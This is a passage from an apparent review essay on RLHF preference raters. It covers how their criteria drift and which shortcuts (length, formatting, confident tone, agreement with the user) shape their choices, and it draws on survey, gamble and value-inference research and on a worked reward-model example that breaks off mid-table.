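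The researchers doubt that the criteria would settle if people graded for longer, because the criteria depended on the output people were grading. Their sessions were too short to test this. If they are right, raters who compare answers from a succession of improving AI systems may keep adjusting their standards instead of settling into a rule. That would create a different problem, because labels from different months would reflect different criteria.

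One participant did show how an early decision might harden into a rule. Twice, this person failed an output that did not seem bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades rather than to save effort. Consistency is usually good in a rater, but it can preserve a first impression that the rater no longer believes.

### When the scale runs out

Lumley (2002), in *Assessment criteria in a large-scale writing test*, shows what trained raters do when their instructions don't cover a case. Four experienced raters thought aloud as they scored essays from an English test that the Australian government used in immigration decisions. They gave each essay up to five points in each of four categories, using a scale that described each level. They mostly kept to the scale, and 89% of their 3,747 comments dealt with features it mentioned. But Lumley had chosen essays for their surprising scores, and on some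 of these the raters had to improvise.

One task asked candidates to describe a house they would like to win in a competition. Some instead explained why they deserved to win it. All four markers had received training and written guidance on this problem. The first treated relevance as a minimum requirement and gave two such essays 1 out of 5 for how well they fulfilled the task. While marking the second essay, she thought her 1 for the first had been harsh and that 2 was probably fairer, but she gave another 1. The second marker compared the two essays with each other and gave the longer one an extra point. The third did not mention relevance, and the fourth objected to irrelevance in only one of the two essays.

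Length also influenced scores, although it wasn't on the scale. The third marker thought a short essay fitted the description for a 4 quite well, but felt that a 4 should have more in it. She went through the categories looking for somewhere to take off marks, found a couple of spelling errors, and gave two 4s and two 3s. Lumley concludes that the quantity of ideas affected all her scores. She was conscientious and put a lot of effort into the decision, but she was still applying a personal criterion. She may have been right that a good answer needs more substance, but a reward model couldn't distinguish her preference from Ines's habit of picking the longer answer.

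Three of the markers looked for linking words, such as conjunctions, when they scored how well an essay held together. Lumley suggests they did this because they had to justify their scores, and a missing conjunction is easier to point to than a weak line of thought. Asking raters to explain their choices may therefore encourage them to judge by whatever is easiest to cite, even if it discourages other shortcuts.

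The markers had at least two years' experience with this test, and Lumley did not follow them over that time, so their habits could have formed in the first week or long before, when they were teachers. They also disagreed about the essays on the house, so on that point each had a personal rule rather than a shared one.

*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025) reports an unusually clear case of a personal rule. Annotators scored 1,000 Estonian texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). In an interview, one annotator described looking first at the adjectives and then at the purpose of the text. If the text was meant to sell something, the annotator felt a need to score it as more subjective, even without the usual adjectives. About a third of the texts were advertisements, so the rule could have affected many scores. The rule was not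 in the instructions, but it is hardly a shortcut. Working out what a text is for takes more thought than spotting adjectives, and an advertisement does give one side's view.

Two of the annotators scored 250 of the texts again four months later. Their new scores correlated with their old ones at 0.58 and 0.42, lower than one would expect from people applying steady rules. However, Gailit and colleagues had chosen 220 of these texts because the original scores differed sharply. Scores that are extreme partly by chance tend to be less extreme the second time, so the annotators probably changed less than these correlations suggest.

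### Telling fatigue, learning and rules apart

It is natural to expect raters to learn gradually, as Rabiger, Spiliopoulou and Saygın (2018), in *How do annotators label short texts?*, point out. It is equally natural to expect them to tire, and a rater can do both in one afternoon. To see how the results would differ from those of a settled rule, suppose that a rater's chance of picking the longer of two answers depends on two things:

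P(picks longer) = σ(a × quality + b × length)

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. Quality is how much better the longer answer is (negative if it is worse), and length is how much longer it is. The rater gives quality and length the weights a and b. The weights in the table are invented, and in each pair one answer is one unit longer and either one unit better or one unit worse.

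| State of the rater | a | b | Picks the longer answer when it is better | Picks the longer answer when it is worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 2 | 0.5 | 92% | 18% |
| Tired | 1 | 0.25 | 78% | 32% |
| After learning | 3 | 0.2 | 96% | 6% |
| Settled on length | 0.5 | 2 | 92% | 82% |

If fatigue only makes a rater less attentive, it weakens the weight they give to both quality and length, which pulls the probability of each choice towards 50% but not past it. A rater who picks a worse but longer answer four times in five must therefore be giving real weight to length. This rule is visible only in pairs where length and quality conflict, because when the longer answer is also better, a rater who has settled on length makes the same choices as a fresh one.

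Fatigue may also make a rater rely more on length, as it did with Ines. A tired rater and one with a settled rule could then look the same at the end of a shift and differ only the next morning.

Speed is a poor guide to whether a rater has adopted a rule, because boredom and practice can also make people faster. Self-consistency is not much better. Raters who have learned the task tend to make the same choice when they see a pair again, but so do raters who always pick the longer answer, so both will tend to do well if an employer tests them with repeated pairs.

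None of the studies described here fully separates the three explanations. Beck and colleagues recorded the position of each tweet, but they had no independent measure of the right label and no second session. Mathur and colleagues had both positions and expert labels and found something that looks like learning, but they measured the influence of the previous item, not of a cue such as length. The nine experts in Amershi's experiment came back after four weeks, so tiredness probably doesn't explain their lopsided changes, but the figures don't show whether their new boundaries were better than the old ones. The most direct evidence on shortcuts counts against the idea that they build up during the work. Malaviya and colleagues found almost no link between how far crowd workers had got in a task and how much they used heuristics.

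The evidence that raters change their criteria is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they settle on an easy cue. Most of it also comes from experts and trained markers, several of whom were working hard. To find out whether paid raters like Ines settle on length, researchers would have to give them comparable pairs on the first morning, at the end of the day and after a rest, in a different random order for each person. Some of the pairs would need to include a shorter answer that experts had judged better.

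## Which shortcuts do people use when they compare AI answers, and do they share them?

Raters may already have a shortcut rule when they start the job, and if most of them share the same one, the labels will favor answers that fit it from the first day. Researchers have looked mainly at five cues: length, formatting, a confident tone, agreement with the user, and position on the screen. Most of the evidence comes from records of which answer people chose. These records can show that choices follow a cue, but seldom why.

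### Length and formatting

Compar:IA is a website run by the French government, where visitors put a question to two anonymous AI models and pick the better answer. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 of these votes, on answers from 116 models. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model with one term for the AI model that wrote each answer and further terms for how the answer looked and read. Without the term for the AI model, bold text could seem to win votes just because the best models use a lot of it.

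Each effect is a change in the odds of winning, which are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. It applies when two answers differ by one standard deviation, a measure of how much the answers in a pair typically differ. With all the features in the model, more bold text went with 11% higher odds and greater length with 8% higher odds. An answer that would otherwise win half its comparisons would win about 53% with the extra bold text, or 52% with the extra length.

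Length mattered more when the answers were short. In the half of the data with shorter answers, each standard deviation of extra length went with 45% higher odds of being chosen, compared with 6% in the half with longer answers. This looks more like raters wanting enough detail than always picking the longer answer, although the same difference in length is also harder to notice between two long texts.

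The separate figures deserve caution because long answers also tend to contain more bold text and lists. Taken alone, bold text went with 27% higher odds of an answer being preferred. This fell to 19% when Zilinskas and colleagues accounted for the other kinds of formatting, and to 11% when they also accounted for length and language. The figure for lists fell from 17% to about 2%, which could be chance.

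Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, found a larger effect of formatting on Chatbot Arena (also called LMArena), a similar site with visitors from many countries. They used a program to find ways that paired answers tend to differ, rather than choosing cues beforehand. A language model then described each difference, and a regression measured how well it predicted people's choices when length was held equal. Answers with headings, lists and bold text had a win rate 19 percentage points higher than answers without them. The regression did not account for which AI model wrote each answer, so part of that gap may exist because better models used more formatting.

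An experiment can avoid this problem by using *counterfactual pairs*, which are two versions of an answer that differ in only one cue. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), a language model rewrote answers to make them longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, and people compared 100 pairs for each cue. Reward models heavily favoured lists, and people favoured them about as much. Averaged over the five cues, however, people were slightly less likely to choose the version with more of the cue (a correlation of −0.12).

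So not every cue sways people when the content stays the same. But the experiment gave participants little reason to take shortcuts, unlike Ines, who was on her fortieth pair and behind on her earnings. For four of the five cues, each participant judged at most three pairs, had to justify every choice in writing, and earned the equivalent of $15 an hour.

### Confident tone

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone hides errors. They collected 1,500 AI-written summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in various styles, including some that the models were told to write assertively or cautiously. One group of crowd workers marked the errors in each answer, a second scored its overall quality, and a third rated how assertive it was. The researchers then checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true number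 of errors.

The workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them when the answer was assertive. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without special instructions, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones.

Inattention does not explain this well. In another part of the study, Hosking and colleagues included answers that a model had written for a different question, and workers gave these lower scores more than 97% of the time. But the workers also rated the misplaced answers as less factual, although their facts should have been no worse. This resembles the halo effect, with people seeing errors in an answer once they had decided it was bad.

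This early result has some clear weaknesses. The researchers acted as their own experts, and the instruction to be cautious changed the content as well as the tone, since cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. Assertiveness also correlated with the quality scores (0.68), but Hosking and colleagues point out that answers may seem more assertive to people because they are good.

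Later evidence is mixed on whether people prefer confident answers. Movva and colleagues found that answers which expressed uncertainty or deflected the question won 14 points less often in HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons that Anthropic collected from crowd workers. Definite, unqualified replies won 8 points more often on the discussion site Reddit, but answers that asserted a definite opinion won 8 points less often in PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial subjects. The preference for confidence therefore seems to depend on the subject. These figures don't replicate Hosking's main result, because they record which answers people chose, not which errors they missed.

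Raters miss enough errors that tone can affect their choices. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes a test in which researchers inserted one to three wrong names, dates or numbers into one of two long answers of similar style. Three raters called a tie in 18% of cases. In the rest, they chose the answer with the inserted errors 23% of the time.

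### Agreement with the user

AI systems often tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked whether human choices encourage it. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each of 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed the chance that people preferred an answer.

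The strongest features moved that chance from 50% to about 56%. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and truthfulness helped too. This was another early result, and an AI system labeled the features, which overlap, so it can't show that raters chose an answer *because* it agreed with the user.

Sharma and colleagues also ran an experiment with 266 common misconceptions. Crowd workers, who could not look anything up, chose between an answer that corrected the misconception and one that endorsed it persuasively. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was difficult. When they chose the false answer, they probably couldn't tell which answer was true and went with the more convincing one. Flattery doesn't explain these choices, because the workers were not the users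 who held the mistaken beliefs.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) returned to the question in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. Because an answer should agree with a user who is right, they had an AI grader judge both whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer supported it. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable answer was chosen than the less agreeable one. Community Alignment, the third data set, contains choices by people in five countries.

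| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about facts | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the data set that Sharma and colleagues used, agreement still predicts the choice, but much less when the user makes an invalid moral claim. If raters rewarded agreement regardless of the claim, the gap would be about the same in every row. Sharma and colleagues' finding is still correct, but some of the agreement they measured was appropriate.

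The Chatbot Arena result is more worrying, because agreement with the user mattered most when the user's moral claim was invalid. Visitors to the site judge answers to their own questions, so they may be choosing answers that take their side, whereas the HH-RLHF workers were only playing the part of a user. When Bharadwaj and colleagues gave people a plain and a flattering version of the same answer, they chose the flattering one about half the time, which suggests that flattery has little effect when it is aimed at somebody else.

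### Position on the screen

In survey research, favouring the first or last option is one of the better-supported signs of low effort. People comparing AI answers don't seem to do this, or at least they don't all favour the same position. On Compar:IA, the first answer won 49.94% of the votes. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that people in another large data set chose the second answer almost exactly half the time, while all three AI judges tended to favour the second answer.

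Some people may still click by position, since opposite habits cancel out, but an even split does rule out a strong *shared* rule.

### How widely do raters share the other rules?

If a cue predicts the choices of thousands of people, either more of them must lean towards it than away from it, or those who lean towards it must do so more strongly. We can't tell from the average how many people are responsible. Suppose the longer answer wins 55% of the comparisons in which length has no bearing on quality. Every rater might lean slightly towards length, or one rater in ten might always pick the longer answer while the other nine ignore length. To find out, researchers need to know which labels came from the same person, and the public Compar:IA data contain no user identifiers.

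The Community Alignment dataset identifies its raters. Movva and colleagues predicted choices better when they gave each rater personal weights for some of the more subjective features. So people doing the same kind of task in the same project differ in which features they like or how much they like them.

Preferences can differ even more between projects. Reddit users like jokes and informal language, while raters in HH-RLHF and PRISM dislike them. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote heavily against refusals, which have a win rate 31 points lower than other answers, but HH-RLHF workers preferred answers that refused violent or illegal requests to answers that complied. Some of this may come from differences in the prompts and answers. Still, these preferences seem to depend on who the raters are and what task they are doing, rather than being fixed human habits.

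### What could make raters lean the same way?

One possible source of shared shortcuts is the task instructions. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 data sets for testing language understanding, in which crowd workers had written questions after reading a few examples in the instructions. On average, 73% of the examples followed one dominant pattern, and so did about 61% of the questions workers then wrote. For a data set about how long events last, all the examples used "how long", and so did 88% of the questions. For two data sets, the researchers also compared questions written with and without examples, and the pattern was much less common without them.

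Another possible explanation is that people who compare AI answers share rules because they learned them from the examples in their guidelines. If every model answer in the guidelines is long and full of headings, a conscientious rater may conclude that this is what the company wants. She would be following instructions as she understood them, so telling her to try harder would not help. But Parmar and colleagues studied workers who were writing questions, and imitating an example is an obvious way to do that. It is not yet known whether examples have as much influence on people who compare answers.

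Hiring and quality checks can also make raters more alike. Lodoen and Orchard (2025) report in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that OpenAI selected raters who agreed with one another and Anthropic selected people who wrote well. Raters selected for agreement may share shortcuts as well as standards. Good writers may have better judgement, as Anthropic's researchers hoped, or they may just share a liking for tidy prose.

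Reviewers who reward agreement give raters a reason to guess what others will choose. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers asked workers to label statements as they thought most other workers would, and the labels became more consistent. A rater guessing the majority's choice needs a cue that everyone can see, and the length of an answer would work well.

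Hettiachchi and colleagues had 109 crowd workers label misogynistic tweets, and interviewed nine workers about how they did such tasks. The workers' politics, personalities and attitudes affected their labels, which would tend to make raters disagree. The interviews suggest that the structure of the work matters too. On platforms like the one in the study, clients pay by the piece and can refuse to pay for work that doesn't satisfy them. Piece rates and tight time limits put the same pressure on everyone, but they don't determine which cue people use. The tips that crowd workers trade online could lead them to the same cue, but none of the studies described here shows that a rule for comparing AI answers came from such a tip.

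*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) summarises press reports that large AI companies hire workers through outside vendors, which often concentrate their teams in a few places and charge far more than the workers receive. The reports also describe insecure contracts, high daily workloads, and repeated exposure to violent or abusive material with little support. They mostly concern people who moderate content or label it for safety. Much less is public about the people who compare chatbot answers, though some may do both jobs for the same vendor.

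### Strain as a common cause

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that such conditions could change many raters' choices in the same way. They propose that people under lasting strain come to prefer answers that comfort the user immediately, validate their feelings without reservation, and put off giving advice. If a fraction f of the labels come from people in this state, and the state changes the probability of a certain choice by δ, the average probability across all labels changes by f × δ. For example, if strain affects 20% of the labels and shifts the probability for those labels by 15 percentage points, the average shifts by 3 points.

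Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and a plan for an audit. They have not measured the state of any rater, and the numbers in their examples are illustrations. Their most direct prediction is that raters will increasingly favour validating answers as their exposure to distressing material accumulates, but only companies with records for each rater can test this. The hypothesis would lose support if raters' choices stayed stable over time, after allowing for changes in topics, AI models and guidelines.

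Outsiders can test some of the other predictions by examining finished AI systems. One prediction is that systems trained by strained raters will be especially comforting when a user is distressed or lonely, and close to normal on neutral questions. But Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that a company might train its system to behave this way on purpose, so the pattern would be weak evidence about the raters.

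### A shortcut or a taste?

A vote for the answer with a numbered list doesn't show whether the rater used the list as a shortcut or read both answers and preferred the one with the list.

Zilinskas and colleagues tested indirectly whether formatting misled voters. If it did, removing its influence should bring the ranking of AI models closer to rankings based on tests of ability. For 38 models, the correlation with an index that combines many such tests did not improve. It was 0.72 before the adjustment and 0.70 after it, a difference well within chance. But tests of ability don't measure whether an answer is pleasant to read, so this result doesn't settle whether formatting misled voters.

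Some people may use bold text as a shortcut when they compare answers. Bold text went with 30% higher odds of winning when people voted after one question, but only 7% higher odds when they had asked two or more (both figures account for other formatting but not length). Variety of vocabulary, which people can notice only by reading, mattered almost as much in longer conversations as in short ones. Perhaps people who stay longer read more and rely less on appearance. However, visitors decide whether to continue, and those who do may have different questions or tastes.

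The reasons people give for their choices fit a taste better than a shortcut. Movva and colleagues looked at 5,000 comparisons from Community Alignment in which raters had written down why they chose an answer. They found that 60% of these explanations matched at least one of the main differences their program had detected between the two answers, compared with 33% when the differences were picked at random from those not present in the pair. People who say they chose an answer for its practical steps may well value practical steps, but people are not very good at explaining their own choices and may mention whatever is easiest to point to.

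Zilinskas and colleagues call for an experiment that varies presentation while keeping the content fixed. This would show whether formatting *causes* people to choose an answer, but not whether they use it as a shortcut or sincerely prefer lists. To separate the two, researchers would also have to vary how much effort raters can make, by having some judge a pair in a hurry and others judge the same pair with plenty of time and a way to check facts. If the preference for lists shrinks when people can read and check, it was at least partly a shortcut, but if it stays the same, it is probably a taste.

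Another sign of a shortcut is that a cue stops people from noticing things they were asked to look for. For example, a rater may miss an error in a longer answer because the answer looks thorough, which is different from seeing the error and still preferring the answer for its detail. The best evidence of a shortcut by this standard is for confident tone, because the workers in Hosking's experiment were asked to find factual errors and had no reason to want to miss them. The evidence so far on length and formatting fits a taste about as well as a shortcut.

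## Is there a considered judgement behind a shortcut answer?

Calling Ines's fortieth choice a shortcut assumes that she had a better judgement to give. Some researchers think that people usually do have one, but that careless answering hides it. Others think that people often have no opinion until somebody asks for it. A third view is that a simple rule can produce judgements as good as those from careful weighing. Political scientists and psychologists have argued about this since the 1960s, mostly using evidence from surveys and gambles.

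### Real opinions and coin flips

In the late 1950s, researchers asked the same Americans the same policy questions several times, about two years apart. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side twice, compared with the 10 expected from coin flips. The political scientist Philip Converse concluded in 1964 that many respondents had no opinion and had answered more or less at random. Researchers now call such answers non-attitudes.

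Converse found that people's answers from four years earlier predicted their current answers just as well as those from two years earlier. If people had been changing their minds, the more recent answers should have predicted better. The pattern fits a mixture of people who never change and people who answer at random. If a share s never changes and the rest flip coins, the share who take the same side twice is s + (1 − s)/2. Setting this to 65% gives s = 30%. On the question that fit the pattern best, about the roles of government and private business in housing and electricity, Converse put the share with real opinions below 20%.

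In Achen's model in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975), vague question wording adds error to people's answers, and this error explained nearly all the inconsistency in the earlier data. Zaller and Feldman (1992) say scholars on this side believe in "true attitudes" that hardly change. If raters are like this, Ines does have a judgement about the banking panic, and a better task would bring it out.

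Researchers on Achen's side also found that averaging people's answers to several questions makes their views look more stable. But averaging reduces random error whether it comes from the question or the person. Freeder, Lenz and Turney, in *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”*, therefore compared different people on the same four economic questions, asked in 1972 and 1976. The correlation between earlier and later scores was 0.88 among people who knew where the presidential candidates stood on all four issues, and 0.36 among people who could not place the candidates on any of them. Both groups answered the same vague questions, so the wording can't be the main cause. Freeder and colleagues estimate that only 20 to 40% of Americans have stable views on many issues.

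But stable views aren't always considered ones. Some of the informed people had probably thought about the issues, while others may have learned their party's position and adopted it, which is also a shortcut. A rater who always picks the longer answer has stable preferences too.

Zaller and Feldman take a position between these two. They argue that people hold many conflicting considerations and answer from the ones that come to mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of the thoughts Ines could have about a pair favour the shorter answer. If she goes by the first thought that occurs to her, she picks the shorter answer 60% of the time. If she goes by the majority of five thoughts, she picks it 68% of the time, and with 25 thoughts, 85%. She has no ready-made opinion, but her choice converges on the shorter answer as she thinks for longer. This no longer holds if the thoughts that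 come to mind aren't a fair sample of those she could have. With eight paragraphs on the screen, she may keep thinking of thoroughness and never of brevity.

### Preferences made on the spot

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when somebody asks for it, instead of looking one up. Some of the best evidence comes from his earlier work with Sarah Lichtenstein. They offered students pairs of bets like this one:

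| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 99% to win $4 | 1% to lose $1 | $3.95 |
| Riskier bet | 33% to win $16 | 67% to lose $2 | $3.94 |

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971), 173 students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In every pair where they had chosen the safer bet, 127 of the students asked more for the riskier one, although people should ask more for the bet they would rather play. Across all the answers, this kind of reversal occurred 42.5% of the time and the opposite kind 3%, a difference too lopsided for random slips to explain.

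Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough for the chance of losing. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, and people focus more on the odds.

The reversals persisted with real money and careful instructions. In a smaller experiment, 14 students answered everything three times and then played the bets, and 11 of them still reversed at least once. In one interview that Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, a student priced the riskier bet at 550 points and the safer one at 400, but always chose the safer one. Lichtenstein pointed out that she could sell him the riskier bet for 550, exchange it for the safer one, and buy that back for 401. He would then be 149 points poorer and own neither bet. He saw the problem, but said that cutting his price below 400 would be "just to make myself look rational".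 Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversals in Las Vegas (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*).

Raters' preferences could reverse in the same way. Someone who picks the first of two answers when comparing them side by side might give the second a higher score when rating them separately. It isn't obvious which judgement would be the mistake, so the format may partly determine the values a reward model learns. However, Lichtenstein and Slovic matched the bets in average value, so their results don't suggest that people would confuse a good bet with a terrible one. Similarly, a rater who finds an invented legal deadline in one answer has a solid reason to prefer the other.

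Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, apply these ideas to raters. Some AI answers, such as a routine greeting, give people almost nothing to prefer, but the rater must still respond. In other cases a rater constructs a preference from whatever stands out. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters also have genuine preferences, and propose to identify them by testing whether people answer consistently. But sincere, consistent raters can still be judging different things. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and the reward model will combine their labels as if they had answered the same question.

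### When a simple rule judges well

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that a judgement based on less information is not necessarily worse. One rule he and his colleagues studied is take-the-best. To guess which of two cities is larger, a person checks the most reliable cue first, such as whether one of them is a capital, and moves on to the next cue only if the first doesn't distinguish them. In tests on real data, this rule often predicted new cases as well as a statistical formula that weighed every cue, and sometimes better. The formula can fit accidents in the data used to build it, and the simpler rule is less prone to this error. Gigerenzer argues that such a rule works only where its cues are good guides.

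A shortcut based on length could be more accurate than careful judgement. Suppose the longer answer is better in 80 of 100 pairs. A rater who always picks it is right 80 times, while a careful rater who can't check the facts and misjudges a quarter of the pairs is right 75 times. If all we want is the largest number of correct labels, we should prefer the shortcut.

The two raters make different mistakes, however. The careful rater's 25 errors are spread over both kinds of pair, and she picks the shorter answer in 15 of the 20 cases where it is better. A reward model trained on her labels might learn what makes a short answer good. The other rater never picks the shorter answer, so that rater's labels contain no examples of a shorter answer being preferred.

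Lichtenstein and Slovic defended their students on similar grounds, arguing that rough methods of pricing a bet may save effort and do little harm, provided the world is "not designed to take advantage" of them. Reinforcement learning doesn't meet that condition well, because it searches for whatever earns a high score, including answers that are long for no good reason. A rule can therefore give accurate labels for the answers raters see and still be a poor guide to the answers an AI system later learns to write.

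### Two hundred swapped answers

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people notice when someone else changes their choice. Fifty crowd workers each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from HH-RLHF. After half of the choices, a new page showed one answer under a heading that identified it as their choice, and asked them to explain why it was better. Four times per person, the page instead showed the answer they had rejected. This answer had no A or B label, and the other answer was no longer visible.

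The participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unchallenged. Of the 50 people, 39 never objected at all. Their explanations fell into four groups:

| What the explanation contained | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Details from the rejected answer on the screen | 42 | 21% |
| Details from the answer they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Only vague praise | 71 | 35.5% |
| An objection to the swap | 18 | 9% |

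One participant had chosen an explanation of how people came to associate the planet Venus with Lucifer. The page then showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer *is* a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

In about a fifth of the swaps, people justified an answer they had just turned down. This makes a rater's stated reasons weak evidence of how the rater chose. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people have little direct access to their own mental processes. Wu describes their experiment with four identical pairs of stockings, in which people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and people gave reasons based on differences that didn't exist. Similarly, Ines could pick an answer for its length and sincerely say she liked its detail. But people had no good reason to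 report when the stockings were identical, and they may explain their choices more accurately when the options differ.

Wu takes the results as evidence that raters construct their preferences while answering. The experiment is consistent with that, but it does not prove preferences are unstable, because nobody judged the same pair twice. A person can forget which of two unfamiliar texts they picked and still pick the same one next time. Details from the original choice also appeared in more explanations than details from the swapped answer, so raters often remembered something of their first judgement.

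Some people may have noticed the swap and kept quiet. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the person reported it in the written explanation, and nine people who never objected described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Detection also depends on the subject. In earlier experiments by other researchers, people detected about 13% of swaps between photographs of faces, but a third to a half of swaps when the choices concerned their own moral views. People seem to defend a judgement better when they held it before the experiment began.

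The 91% figure also does not estimate how many training labels are wrong, because the swap came after the choice, and in ordinary rating work the original choice goes into the data. Wu separately trained reward models on labels with deliberate errors, but the human experiment did not measure whether the first choice was careful, hurried or based on length.

### Why choices alone can't reveal values

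Suppose we knew exactly what Ines would choose in every possible pair. We still couldn't work out what she values from her choices alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. Observers see only the resulting behaviour, π:

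p(R) = π

For any behaviour and any set of wants, some planner connects the two. The proof is short: one can always imagine a planner that ignores R and produces π regardless. If Ines always picks the longer answer, at least four explanations fit:

| What Ines wants | How she decides |
|---|---|
| Long answers | She chooses what she wants |
| Accurate answers | She assumes that longer answers are more accurate |
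| Short answers | She always chooses the opposite of what she wants |
| Nothing in particular | She picks the longer answer out of habit |

The third explanation is absurd, but no choice Ines makes can rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do to break such ties, doesn't help. Reversing both what she wants and how she acts on it leaves her behaviour unchanged, as two minus signs cancel, and adds very little to the description. They also argue, without a full proof, that the sensible explanation of a human being is more complicated than some of the absurd ones, because it has to specify every bias and its strength.

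A less absurd tie arises in a poker game. Alice has a very strong hand that only one unlikely hand could beat, and she stays in even though Bob is betting with great confidence. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. These opposite motives lead to the same move. Even if we watched her in other games, we would need assumptions about people's motives and mistakes to tell which explanation is right.

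Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. Developers make one when they treat the Bradley-Terry model's scores as values. They assume that people choose according to what they value, with some random error. Then a rater who steadily picks longer answers values length, and there is no such thing as a shared shortcut. We could assume instead that people get closer to what they want when they have more time and information. In that case, if Ines picks the long answer in a hurry and the short one after checking the facts, her first choice was a mistake. Or we could assume that she accepts her instructions, in which case choosing a less accurate answer is a mistake however long she thought about it.

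The last two assumptions can conflict. After an hour's thought, a rater may still prefer a warm answer to an accurate one, although her instructions put accuracy first. The idea of a considered judgement combines both assumptions, so anyone who uses it takes a position on what should count as her real view. That position is reasonable, and most people judge one another in much the same way. But it means that more labels of the same kind won't separate values from shortcuts. Even if an experiment compares hurried choices with careful ones, someone still has to argue that the careful ones are better.

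### What the rater is there to do

Whether a shortcut is a fault also depends on why the developers wanted the rater's choice. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters, who may extend the designers' own judgement, supply independent evidence, or exercise authority on behalf of the public. Coyne does not discuss shortcuts, but a shortcut causes a different problem in each role.

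In the first role, a rater should choose what the designers would have chosen. OpenAI's researchers described InstructGPT this way, saying they were aligning the system to their own preferences. A length rule is then a fault only where it departs from the designers' preferences. The rule may reproduce their judgement well if they like long answers, and they can overrule the label if they don't.

When raters supply evidence on a question with a right answer, such as whether a medical dose is correct, a shared shortcut is especially harmful because it makes many raters little more informative than one. If 11 raters each have a 70% chance of being right and make their errors independently, the majority is right about 92% of the time. If all 11 rely on one cue that is right 70% of the time, the majority is also right 70% of the time, but their agreement makes the answer look more certain.

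Labels are sometimes used as evidence of what a community thinks, for example whether it would find a joke offensive. A rater's quick reaction might then be useful, since other people react quickly too. But if the rater was hurrying because of the pay, the label may reflect working conditions more than the community's views.

Raters have authority when their choices count because they represent the public, as a jury's verdict does. Coyne suggests this role for questions such as whether an AI system should take a stance on a political controversy. Such questions may have no correct answer for a shortcut to miss, so the rater's fault is closer to that of a juror who votes without listening to the evidence. Designers who replaced hasty choices with their own would defeat the purpose of asking raters. The remedy is to give raters the time and information to decide properly, and then to accept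 what they choose.

A single rating job can involve all of these roles. Coyne recommends separating them. For example, designers might settle questions of style themselves, while people with relevant knowledge judge factual accuracy. Instructions to pick the more helpful, truthful and harmless answer don't specify whose standard raters should apply.

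## Why would training turn a shared rule into a learned value?

The Bradley-Terry formula has no separate term for a rater's shortcut, so when many raters share one, the reward model can only fit its effect through the scores it gives responses.

### Four kinds of pair

In a simplified example, raters compare two answers, A and B. A is either one unit better or one unit worse than B, and either one unit longer or one unit shorter. The four combinations are equally common, so length is unrelated to quality. In 70% of judgements, the rater reads carefully and picks the better answer nine times in ten. In the other 30%, the rater picks the longer one, as Ines did on her fortieth pair.

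When A is better and longer, raters choose it 93% of the time, with 63% coming from careful judgements (0.7 × 0.9) and 30% from hurried ones. When A is better but shorter, they choose it only 63% of the time.

| A compared with B | Chance that raters choose A | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Better and longer | 93% | +2.59 |
| Better and shorter | 63% | +0.53 |
| Worse and longer | 37% | −0.53 |
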